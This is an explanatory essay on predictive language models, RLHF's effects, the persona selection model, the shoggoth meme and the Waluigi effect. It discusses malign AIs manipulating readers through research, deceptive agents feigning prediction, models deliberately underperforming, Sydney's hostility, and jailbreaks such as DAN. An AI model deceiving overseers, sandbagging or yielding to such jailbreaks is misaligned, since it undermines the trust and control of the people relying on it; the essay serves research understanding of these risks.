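Suppose the prompt introduces a brilliant alignment paper from the near future. Before taking the paper's quality into account, the predictor gives a 1% probability that an AI wrote it. An AI would write a paper this good half the time, and a human one time in a thousand. Bayes' rule weighs the two explanations by how well each accounts for the paper:

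$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{paper})=\frac{0.01\times 0.5}{0.01\times 0.5+0.99\times 0.001}=\frac{0.005}{0.00599}\approx 0.83$$

The predictor should therefore assign about 83% probability to an AI author, and most samples would be its guess at what that AI would write. Some of these AIs might be malign, and a malign superintelligence could publish alignment research designed to manipulate anyone who had asked a predictor for it. This matters even if the predictor is not superintelligent, just as nobody should trust a human researcher who is doing their best to write what such an AI would write. It also matters even if the training text contains nothing by a malign AI, because the predictor only needs to consider such an AI possible. Hubinger's team assumed for planning purposes that reading such a text is always fatal. This is deliberately pessimistic, since a weak model may guess poorly.

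### Changing the odds

Most of the team's proposed remedies change one number in the calculation. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each change affects the result.

| Prompt | AI author, before considering quality | Chance an AI would write it | Chance a human would write it | AI author, after considering quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant paper, near future | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 83% |
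| Same paper, after a disaster stops chip production | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% | 33% |
| Same paper, predicted from old text at a time before powerful AI | 0.001% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Modest advance, near future | 1% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Brilliant paper, ten years later | 10% | 50% | 1% | 85% |

Giving the imagined researchers ten more years makes a human author ten times as likely to succeed, but it also gives other people time to build powerful AI, so the result hardly changes. Predicting the past works best in the table, but a model trained only on old text has less information to use, and a model also trained on newer text has information showing that the imagined past never happened.

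Users could describe a world with less AI in it, such as one where a nuclear war has set civilisation back but some alignment researchers have survived and kept working. If the researchers in the story find a solution, people in the real world could use it. However, a superintelligence might already exist in secret and be able to fake all the evidence in the prompt. Suppose the predictor gives this a probability of 1 in 10,000, gives such a war a probability of 1 in 100, and expects the survivors to write a paper with the solution one time in 1,000. The story then has a probability of 1 in 100,000 of being true, so the predictor should give the hidden AI a probability of about 91%. Without the war in the story, that figure would be only about 9%. A more elaborate story can therefore make the prompt more dangerous. The calculation assumes that the hidden AI knows exactly what users will ask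 for, which Hubinger's team admitted is not fully true.

Another remedy is to describe a world in which every leading company builds AI by a careful method, so that the author, even if it is an AI, is more likely to be benign. If this cut the malign share of AI authors from half to a tenth, the chance of a malign author in the first row would fall from 42% to 8%. But users would have to know which method is safe, and if they knew that, they could use it themselves.

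Users could also split the research into modest pieces. If each of ten prompts has an independent 9% risk of producing an AI author, the chance that at least one does is about 61%. If the predictor can already determine whether an AI would write such papers, and only the users are unsure, all ten prompts give the same result and the overall risk stays near 9%. Users cannot safely feed one piece of output into the next prompt, because a year's research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. This makes it hard to combine the plan with imitative amplification, which Hubinger described in 2020.

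Finally, developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model learns never to predict an AI author. A few missed documents would contradict that lesson, and a malign AI could persuade people to write text that served its goals. Some such measure becomes more necessary as AI systems write more of the web. If AIs wrote 30% of papers, there would be an 81% chance that an AI wrote the modest advance in the table.

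These calculations also show that the plan is circular. If the real future contains dangerous AI, a good predictor will predict it, so asking about the future is safest when the future was already going to be safe. The plan helps only if users can describe a safer world than the real one without making the prompt too unlikely. Hubinger's team cited an earlier analysis that found such prompts can work well when, by the predictor's estimate, a malign superintelligence probably does not exist yet.

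### Predictions that fulfil themselves

A prediction can change the event it describes if people act on it. Suppose traders consult a model about a share. If it predicts a fall, many of them sell, and the price falls 90% of the time. If it predicts a rise, the price rises 70% of the time. A model that picks the prediction more likely to come true will predict the fall and help to cause it.

Pretraining neither rewards nor penalises a model for attending to its own influence, so it does not determine whether the model would reason this way. The worry is greater for a powerful system, because it could bring about outcomes that are much easier to predict, for example by killing people.

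Hubinger's team considered asking about a world in which nobody reads the prediction. People could promise to ignore the model's answer whenever a random number generator produced a certain number, and the prompt could then say that this number had come up. But other predictors in that world might work out what the model would have written, and people might read those predictions instead. The team concluded that the imagined world should contain no powerful AI at all, a stricter condition than having no malign AI authors. Asking about the past would also help, though a model that knows it exists might steer its account towards its own creation.

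### Doubting that the evidence is real

A predictor might also assign some probability to its training text having come from a simulation, which the paper calls anthropic capture. For example, a future malign AI might run many simulations of the predictor to influence what it writes. The predictor could then predict that the people or machines running the simulation will suddenly alter the world, and such predictions could be useless or dangerous in the real one.

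No prompt can rule out a simulation, because anything in the prompt could also happen in one. Unlikely prompts make the problem worse, since coincidences are easier to arrange in a simulation than in reality. The team wanted a model that always assumes its data comes from a physical process in which people collect text from real websites, but thought that confirming this would probably require tools for examining the model's inner workings.

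### Stopping at human ability

Prediction allows a model to exceed human ability, as Yudkowsky's factoring example showed, but this plan has to stay near the human level. If a human would write a paper only one time in a million, the predictor should assign more than 99.9% probability to an AI having written it. Hubinger's team set the limit at what a highly capable group of people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. They advised users to ask for gradually better work and stop when the results stop improving, because asking for too much adds risk without any gain.

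They hoped that the first models able to transform the world would fall below this limit and could help researchers align later ones. But other developers might be less careful with similar models. Even at a careful company, a curious employee might ask what share prices will be when they retire and read a manipulative answer.

### Cyborgism

In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and Janus proposed a different way to use base models, partly in response to OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do much of the work of alignment research. GPT had trouble pursuing a goal, following a long argument and keeping track of the real world. Kees and Janus argued that developers who fix these weaknesses are adding the missing parts of a dangerous agent. They preferred to leave the model as a simulator and have a person supply the goals.

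When a person steers a language model with Janus's program Loom, erratic output is an advantage because only the best continuations matter. If one continuation in 20 contains a good idea, 30 continuations have a 79% chance of containing at least one. The person also gets many chances to notice when a text is going wrong. But by Hubinger's reasoning, someone who always keeps the most impressive branch is also accumulating evidence that an AI wrote the text.

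Kees and Janus named three ways the idea could fail. It might not speed up alignment research much, since the evidence was mostly anecdotal. It might gradually turn the model into an agent, because it is usually convenient to let the model do a little more of the steering. Their greatest worry was that it might also help researchers who are making AI more powerful. Commenters questioned whether the person would stay in control, and whether human speed would limit the whole system. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes work on the idea in 2023 at two training programmes for safety researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS.

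### Is the model really a predictor?

The calculations above all assume that the trained model is a predictor. Hubinger's team listed other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and a deceptive agent that only pretends to predict. They thought pretraining was relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, because prediction is a simple goal for a model that already understands the world. A goal such as satisfying human preferences takes much more to specify, which leaves more room for training to produce a simpler, unintended goal instead. But a predictor also needs some rule for how its text is collected, even in strange situations, and a deceptive agent might not need one. The team considered this problem easier than the alternatives, but still unsolved.

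Post-training makes it less certain that the model is still a predictor of human authors, because RLHF might turn it into an agent that pursues high scores. Even if RLHF acts only like a prompt, rewarding helpfulness could lead the model to predict either a helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful. ChatGPT-style assistants also depart more directly from the plan of predicting humans, because their developers train them to present themselves as AI systems.

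When a reader doubted that models infer hidden facts about the world in the way the paper describes, one of its authors replied that the description was only a conceptual aid. The Bayesian calculations therefore describe how an ideal predictor should behave, and a real model may fall well short of that. For example, the GPT-3.5 model that distrusted future dates accepted an article about snow in New York dated July. Another critic argued that a model might notice it was an AI and start performing far below its ability. The critic also argued that waiting for models powerful enough for this plan would be riskier than getting more work out of smaller ones.

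Hubinger's evidence came from a few prompts, but the paper suggested experiments that could test the plan. Researchers could show a model expert and amateur work on the same task and measure how often it attributes each to an AI. If the account is right, the probability of an AI author should rise with the quality of the work in fields where AIs are stronger than people, and fall when the model is shown news that chip production has collapsed. Researchers could also check whether such news makes the model's work worse. In 2026 Tice and colleagues studied a related question, how descriptions of AI in pretraining text affect a model's behaviour, which differs from whether removing text written by AI would make a model predict human authors.

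## Did instruction tuning and RLHF end the imitation of humans?

Few people use base models. The chatbots they use have gone through instruction tuning and RLHF. Hubinger's team admitted that RLHF makes it less certain that a model still predicts human authors. In the ideal case, though, RLHF only changes how often a model gives each of the replies it could already give. Researchers have measured some of the ways real chatbots depart from this ideal.

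### RLHF as a reweighting of the base model

Like Ziegler's team, developers often combine the score with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is a reply, $r$ is the reply's score, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

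Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that $J$ is highest for the base model with each reply reweighted by its score, the result that Janus had cited:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof consists of rewriting $J$ in terms of this model:

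$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so training can raise $J$ only by shrinking the second term, which reaches zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for AI agents, with whole sequences of steps instead of single replies.

Suppose a user asks how to get a wine stain out of a shirt, and the base model has three possible replies.

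| Reply | Base model | Score | After RLHF, β = 1 | After RLHF, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about drinking | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| A one-line tip | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| A clear explanation | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

With $\beta = 1$, the joke is still the most likely reply, but only by a small margin. With $\beta = 0.25$, the model gives the clear explanation nine times out of ten and the joke less than once in 200.

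If two replies have the same score, their relative odds stay the same as in the base model, whatever $\beta$ is. A reply that the base model would never write keeps a probability of zero. A chatbot trained in this ideal way would therefore still only give replies that the base model could have written after learning from human text, even if it nearly always chose the same few. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) accordingly treats this kind of training as a Bayesian update of the base model.

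### Why real training departs from the ideal

The training program learns only from replies that the model produces. If an excellent reply to a request has a probability of one in a million, a run that samples 100,000 replies to that request has about a 10% chance of producing it. The formula would make the reply far more likely, but real training would probably never sample it. The formula also leaves out how each adjustment to the parameters affects the model's replies to other requests.

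The formula also magnifies errors in the reward model's scores. With $\beta = 0.25$, a reply that the reward model overrates by one point becomes about 55 times as likely relative to the others. The penalty does little to fix this. Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that, at the same distance from the starting model, training with an explicit penalty achieves a higher reward model score but doesn't produce more of what people actually want. They add that using the penalty often differs little from stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

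Developers also commonly measure that distance from the instruction-tuned model, not the base model. The penalty therefore doesn't limit how far instruction tuning has already moved the model towards the writing of hired contractors.

### Confidence and variety

A base model's probabilities are often well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the answers it assigns a 70% probability are right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions and that post-training made it less so. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, also warns that RLHF may make a model lose its calibration, because it shifts probability towards answers that were already likely.

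Suppose a base model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. It assigns 70% probability to the answer it finds more likely, and that answer is right on 70 of the questions. If the reward model always scores that answer one point above the alternative, perhaps because it sounds more plausible, then with $\beta = 0.25$ the trained model assigns it 99% probability, though it is still right on only 70 questions. The pretraining loss penalises this overconfidence, but RLHF does so only if the reward model does.

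Post-training also tends to make a model's replies more alike, which researchers call mode collapse. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes chatbots whose prose all sounds the same and which refuse to write unrhymed poetry. Janus and others had speculated about such effects before anyone studied them systematically.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the loss of variety in models built on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Some models summarised Reddit posts and others followed general instructions. For each of 500 requests, the team drew 16 replies from a model trained only on examples and 16 from one also trained with RLHF. They counted distinct runs of words, compared the replies' meanings, and checked how often sentences from different replies contradicted each other.

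RLHF substantially reduced the variety of replies to a single request. Replies to different requests also became more alike on some measures, though the effect was smaller. But the models with RLHF did better on unfamiliar material, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts. Kirk's team used GPT-4 to judge quality, after checking that its judgements were a good proxy for human judgements. They set $\beta$ to 0.05, so the formula makes a reply about seven times as likely for every extra 0.1 in its score.

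Both sets of models had already been trained on examples, so the experiment does not show how much variety the base model lost in total. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that training on examples and training on rewards affect variety differently, depending on whether researchers measure it in next-token probabilities or in complete replies. Either way, the loss matters for people who used base models as Janus did with Loom, since 30 continuations are much less useful if they are all nearly the same.

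### Whose opinions?

A loss of variety matters especially for opinions, because people disagree about them. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the responses of 60 groups of Americans.

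Their measure of similarity takes account of how close together the answers are. For a question with $N$ answers in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", it is

$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps by which answers must move to turn the model's spread into the group's. Suppose that a group divides 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four answers. A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67, while a model that gives every answer 25% scores 0.83. A model can therefore agree with a group's most common view and still represent the group worse than random guessing would.

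The team then compared GPT-3's base version, davinci, with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The RLHF model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did, but its similarity to liberal and wealthy people fell least. The base model was about equally close to liberals and to very conservative people, but the RLHF model was clearly closer to liberals. On most questions it gave one answer a probability above 99%. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which exaggerates Democratic opinion.

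Much of the fall in scores probably comes from this certainty rather than a change in political leaning. Some of the base models' high scores may also come from vagueness. OpenAI's ada, one of the smallest models in the test, was closer than davinci to every group in the table, though it probably did not understand those groups better.

The direction of the shift may reflect who trained the models. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT were mostly young and college-educated, with hardly anyone over 65, and older people were among the groups that all nine models represented poorly. But Santurkar and colleagues did not know who had trained OpenAI's commercial models, so they could not test this. AI21's model trained on human feedback still resembled base models, so such training does not always shift opinions in this way.

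The researchers also told each model which group to imitate, by giving it a biography or asking it to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. They tried this for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved modestly towards the group's opinions, but the groups that a model had represented badly were still represented worse than the others. This is evidence against the idea that a suitable prompt can always recover the range of opinion in the training text. The test used only American polls, and its multiple-choice answers may differ from what a chatbot writes in conversation.

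### Which words does post-training change?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much a chat model still behaves like its base model. They gave 1,000 requests to the chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, and had it choose its most probable token at each step of the reply. For each token, they gave the base version the request and the reply so far, and recorded where it ranked the chat version's choice.

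The base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first in 77.7% of cases and among its top three in 92.2%. In a reply about dogs, the base model would also have written the name "Chihuahua" and the facts about the breed's size. The tokens it ranked lower mostly affected the reply's manner, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the words that begin a refusal. The differences were greatest at the start of a reply and shrank as it went on. In two other pairs of models, tuned only on examples, a similarly small share of tokens fell outside the base model's top three.

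Lin's team concluded that such training mostly teaches style, and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. In a second experiment supporting this, they gave base models a fixed prompt containing an instruction and three example answers in a chatbot's style. On the team's own test of 1,000 requests, base models with this prompt matched or beat some models trained with instruction tuning or RLHF. The result fits Cotra's suspicion that GPT-3 knew more about medicine than its ordinary answers showed.

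The 77.7% figure can make the two models seem more alike than they are. The base model saw the chatbot's own words at each step, so it was continuing text that already sounded like a chatbot. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching, a base model working alone would reproduce a 20-token reply only about 0.6% of the time. A single changed token can also determine the rest of the reply, since one that starts with "I cannot" will probably be a refusal. The count of changed tokens is therefore better evidence of where the chatbot's knowledge comes from than of how differently the two models behave. The models in the count had 7 billion parameters, and heavier reinforcement learning may change more tokens.

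### Can a chatbot still pass for a person?

Companies train chatbots to say that they are AI systems, and people often recognise their style. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested whether tuned models can nevertheless imitate an ordinary person. Each participant chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was prompted to take on a humanlike character. They picked a Llama model with the same prompt 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. They picked GPT-4o, included as a baseline, 21% of the time, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s.

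A similar test in Finnish suggests that the result is not limited to English. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges identified the model correctly in 17 of 36 games, were wrong in 16 and could not decide in three. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. But 36 games are too few to rule out that judges are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

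Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, after following Alan Turing's original instructions as closely as they could. Only one participant mistook the language model for a person, and the team called claims that models had passed the test premature. The disagreement shows that success depends on both the rules and the model. Still, Jones and Bergen's result is good evidence that a model can keep its ability to write like an ordinary person after post-training, even if it no longer does so by default.

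### Choosing one character from many

Marks and colleagues call their explanation of this combination the persona selection model. They argue that a language model learns during pretraining to write as many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. For example, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a story in which Linda wants a reference from David for a job he secretly hopes to get himself, and it had David write a lukewarm one. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines its personality, beliefs and aims. A person who chats with Claude is mostly interacting with that character.

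On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose the base model gives a 20% probability to the Assistant being a careful expert, 70% to a confident amateur and 10% to a joker. A training example shows the Assistant admitting that it is unsure. If an expert would write that reply 30% of the time, an amateur 3% and a joker 1%, the updated probability of the expert is

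$$\frac{0.2\times 0.30}{0.2\times 0.30+0.7\times 0.03+0.1\times 0.01}=\frac{0.060}{0.082}\approx 0.73$$

A second example of the same kind raises it to 97%. If real training works roughly like this, it would explain why a few examples can turn a base model into a passable assistant, as in Lin's experiment. It would also explain why training on one narrow bad habit can spoil a chatbot's whole character, since the habit is evidence about who the Assistant is.

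A model can also learn from plain descriptions how an assistant behaves. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so.

The strongest support comes from research on the models' internal workings. Researchers can break down the numbers inside a language model into features, patterns that become active when the text concerns a particular idea. Features found in a base model usually still work in the chatbot made from it. For example, a feature for inner conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet is active both in stories about characters in ethical dilemmas and when the Assistant faces a dilemma itself. When Templeton and colleagues (2024) artificially strengthened features that were active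 on human text showing flattery, secrecy or sarcasm, the Assistant began to behave in those ways. Marks's team concede that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

Lu and colleagues (2025) found what they call the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's internal numbers that tracks how much the character it is writing resembles an AI assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant sits at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed a model the other way, it seemed to stop identifying as an AI assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, also moved it that way. The same axis exists in the base models, where it separates assistant-like human characters from others. This is direct evidence that post-training moved the model to a region that already existed, at least for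 the traits along this axis.

The Assistant's behavior also suggests that the imitation continued. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody would design a chatbot to claim this, but a character based partly on human shopkeepers might well say it. The models also imitate fictional machines. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about concealing a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. It learned this from stories written by people, so it was imitating what people imagine an AI would do.

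### Behaviour that no person would show

Some of what chatbots do is hard to explain as the behaviour of any character. They have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was true, answered that it was false and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make chatbots comply with harmful requests, though such strings would be unlikely to have that effect on a helpful person.

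Marks and colleagues think the model is portraying the character badly in these cases, not departing from it. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may not know the correct temperature. In the arithmetic case, the model may have learned both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it answers "no" to questions that look like tricks. The explanation is plausible but convenient, since almost any strange behaviour can count as a poor portrayal. Behaviour that was both highly competent and unlike any character in the training text would be much harder to explain this way.

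Two other findings rule out the simplest version, in which a chatbot is still a pure predictor and only its probabilities have changed. Post-training creates some new features, often related to refusals or questions about the model's emotions, though they made up less than 1% of features in one study. Chatbots also sometimes keep to the Assistant's ethical limits when the text is not a conversation. Given the opening of a recipe for a biological weapon, formatted as an ordinary document, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes the subject every time. In most other documents, though, a chatbot still writes much as a base model would. For example, given only the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as a line in a computer file.

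Marks and colleagues expect heavier post-training to leave more room for behaviour that does not come from any character. They note that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character to start from, as it did in AlphaZero. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and the three researchers did not notice their character-based explanation becoming less useful, though this is an impression from working with Claude rather than a measurement. They think it could plausibly become much less useful in future. Later chatbots will train on more text by and about earlier ones, so their Assistant may increasingly resemble an AI character instead of a human professional.

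### Style, opinions, personality and reasoning

Post-training ended chatbots' default imitation of the style of the web at large. Most of a chatbot's words are still ones its base model would have predicted, but by default it writes in the style its trainers rewarded. The Turing tests show that it recovers some of the base model's range of styles when a user asks for it.

In the OpenAI models that Santurkar's team tested, imitation of the public's opinions became much weaker. Those models are from 2022 or earlier, and the AI21 result shows that developers' choices matter, so we can't assume the same shift in a current chatbot without testing it.

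Imitation seems to have survived best in personality. A chatbot has one main character instead of thousands, but that character is made largely from traits the model learned by predicting human writing. The character may still be unsafe, because human writing also contains plenty of bad characters.

The answer is least certain for reasoning. Reinforcement learning with checked answers does not reward a model for reasoning like a person, though so far it has mostly strengthened abilities that the base model already had. In February 2026 Marks and colleagues still thought that an unreadable private language might develop in reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, and they were unsure whether the persona selection model rules this out.

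## What do the shoggoth image and the Waluigi effect claim?

If a chatbot's Assistant is a character that a language model writes, what is the model itself like? In the months after ChatGPT's release, many people in AI answered with a drawing of the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, with the Assistant as its smiling mask. In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot seemed to drop its friendly character. Some alignment researchers then argued that training a model to write as a good character makes a bad one easier to bring out. They called this the Waluigi effect, after the spiteful rival of Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's video games.

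### From a tweet to the *New York Times*

The horror writer H. P. Lovecraft invented shoggoths for *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931. They are shapeless creatures that grow eyes and other organs as needed. An ancient race bred them as servants, but they later rebelled. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (Goujon and Ricci, 2024) traces the comparison with AI back to 2015, when a Reddit user saw a shoggoth in a many-eyed picture made with Google's image software. People then compared only the pictures to shoggoths, not the system that made them.

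On 30 December 2022 a Twitter user called lovetheusers wrote that people could not accept the truth about GPT-3 and had modified it to be understandable. Another user, TetraspaceWest, replied with a crude black-and-white drawing of two shoggoths, identical except that the one on the right wore a small smiley-face mask. The left one was labeled "GPT-3" and the right one "GPT-3 + RLHF". The reply got just over 600 likes in two months, according to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes.

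In January 2023 Scott Alexander used the drawing's two creatures as headings in his essay on simulators. In February a user called anthrupad posted a more elaborate version in which the monster's body stood for pretraining, a small human face for instruction tuning and the smiley for RLHF. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used that version to explain the stages of training in a thread that got nearly 700,000 views.

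Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, brought the image to a general audience in the *New York Times* on 30 May 2023. He had seen the shoggoth on a sticker on the laptop of an AI executive, who called it "the most important meme in A.I." The Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) reprinted the opening of his article.

### Three claims in one drawing

People use the drawing to claim that a base model is nothing like a person, that post-training is only a thin cover over it, and that something behind the cover has aims of its own. These claims are independent. A storm-forecasting program, for example, is nothing like a person but has no aims.

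Roose mainly reported the claim about the cover, which some researchers saw as a flimsy mask on a model that was as weird and inscrutable as before. O'Toole (2024) went further in *Meme in AI*, reading the creatures as indifferent to people and the mask as a way for them to pretend to care. Pretending requires aims, and a model's weirdness alone is not evidence that it has them.

The claim that base models are not human-like is compatible with the idea that they imitate humans. Goujon and Ricci connect the original exchange with a statement that GPT-3 is a mirror, so the monster may represent human writing as a whole. A model that can write as a nurse, a conspiracy theorist and a film villain resembles no single person, even if people wrote everything it learned from. Farrell and Shalizi, in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, a June 2023 article for *The Economist*, argued that language models are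 related to much older systems, namely markets and bureaucracies. Those are also made up of people but don't behave like a person.

Speculating on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also applied the picture to people. He suggested that babies start out as pure predictors, and that their parents' rewards and punishments shape them into a character they come to identify with. If he is right, a character that began as a mask can still control almost everything a person does.

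Other readers doubted that the mask hides anything. In March 2023 the LessWrong user Robert_AIZI asked why people assumed there was a real shoggoth and not just a pile of masks. According to Lambert's course lecture *What's With the Shoggoths?*, Gwern Branwen replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must do the acting. Branwen is right that the network does the computing, but a network can compute what a character would do without wanting anything itself.

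### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft began testing a chatbot, code-named Sydney, in its search engine, Bing. It ran on an early version of GPT-4. In a long conversation with Roose it wrote that it wanted to be free and alive. One of his friends in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". In another widely shared conversation, a user asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing kept replying that the year was still 2022 and the film was not out yet, and its replies became hostile when the user corrected it. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns.

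Users also got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, which included rules about what Sydney must not discuss. The LessWrong wiki entry *Waluigi Effect* describes screenshots, possibly fake, in which Bing writes a story about a Sydney who is bound by rules and wants to break them all.

Sydney made the shoggoth image vivid, but it is poor evidence for an alien creature. Machines that long to be alive and free are stock characters in films and novels, and any model trained on the web has many of them in its training data. An intelligence with incomprehensible aims would be unlikely to have exactly the desires a screenwriter would give it. The conversations do show that the chatbot easily dropped the character Microsoft intended. They show less about RLHF, because Microsoft had not described Sydney's training in any detail, and some people suspected that it had used little or no RLHF.

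### Why a good character might imply a bad one

Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect* records that a Twitter user called repligate used the phrase "Waluigi Effect" about Bing on 20 February. Cleo Nardo published the full argument on LessWrong on 2 March, in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023). Nardo argued that after developers train a model to have a desirable trait, users can more easily get it to show the exact opposite.

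Nardo began with the familiar trick of introducing the answerer as an expert, which stops working when the praise becomes absurd. An answerer with an IQ of 9,000 can only be a fictional character, and fictional geniuses often say stupid things, so such extreme flattery should make the answers worse. Adding a sentence that says the story is true doesn't help, because that sentence is also part of the story.

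Rules can backfire in the same way. Suppose a developer's prompt describes a chatbot as firmly opposed to croissants. A reader who met this character on the first page of a novel might guess that he secretly loves croissants and lives under a tyranny that has banned them. A model that has learned how stories go would also assign some probability to his secretly loving them. Nardo called the sincere character the luigi and the secret rebel the waluigi, and described the chatbot as a mixture of both. Outside fiction, too, a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that people there have been discussing them.

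Nardo then argued that the opposite of a character takes very little to specify once a model has the character. Suppose there are 1,024 possible traits, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and saying whether the character has it or its opposite takes one more. Describing a character with five traits then takes 55 bits. Given that character, a single further bit can say "the same, but reversed". In symbols, where $K$ is the length of the shortest description,

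$$K(\text{waluigi}\mid\text{luigi}) \ll K(\text{waluigi})$$

Stories also encourage such reversals, since a villain is often the hero's opposite. In *101 Dalmatians*, a kind couple who love dogs and want a family soon meet Cruella de Vil, who is cruel and childless and wants dogs for their fur.

A reply, *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, argued that training for a desirable trait will not make its opposite easier to elicit if both are simple and already present in the training text. Politeness is probably such a trait. A base model can write rudely after a one-line prompt, so training it to be polite can hardly make rudeness easier to elicit. The effect should be strongest for unusual, elaborate characters that would have been hard to specify in a prompt before the training.

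Nardo's main practical evidence came from jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules. The best known told ChatGPT to act as DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a rebel against OpenAI. Nardo wrote one in which the user belongs to a rebellion and has come to set the chatbot free, and the chatbot responded with claims that OpenAI had tried hard to suppress. This fits the theory, but one commenter pointed out that jailbreaks would work without any Waluigi effect, because more capable models follow strange prompts better anyway. Another proposed testing the theory by comparing how often the bad character appears before and after RLHF, a comparison that Nardo's jailbreaks did not provide.

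### Does the good character always lose?

Nardo conjectured that a model that starts playing a bad character gets stuck in it. A bad character can pretend to be good, so a polite reply never rules it out, but one rude reply rules out a good character for the rest of the conversation, because a good character is never rude. Nardo concluded that any conversation will end up with the bad character if it goes on long enough.

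Bayes' rule does not support this conclusion. Start with a 90% probability of a good character, who always behaves well, and a 10% probability of a bad one, who behaves well on 80% of turns. After $n$ good turns in a row,

$$P(\text{bad}\mid n\text{ good turns})=\frac{0.1\times 0.8^n}{0.9+0.1\times 0.8^n}$$

One bad turn raises this to 100%, as Nardo said. But every good turn lowers it.

| Turns so far | Probability of the bad character if all turns were good | Chance that a bad turn has occurred by now |
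|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 50 | under 0.001% | 10.0% |

The chance of ever seeing a bad turn approaches 10% but never exceeds it. A model that updates perfectly and samples one turn at a time produces the same conversations as a model that picks one character at the start, a good one 90% of the time, and keeps it throughout. The good character never misbehaves. Commenters on Nardo's post made the same objection with a similar example. Microsoft's five-turn limit would have helped little in this case, because two-thirds of the bad characters would have misbehaved by then.

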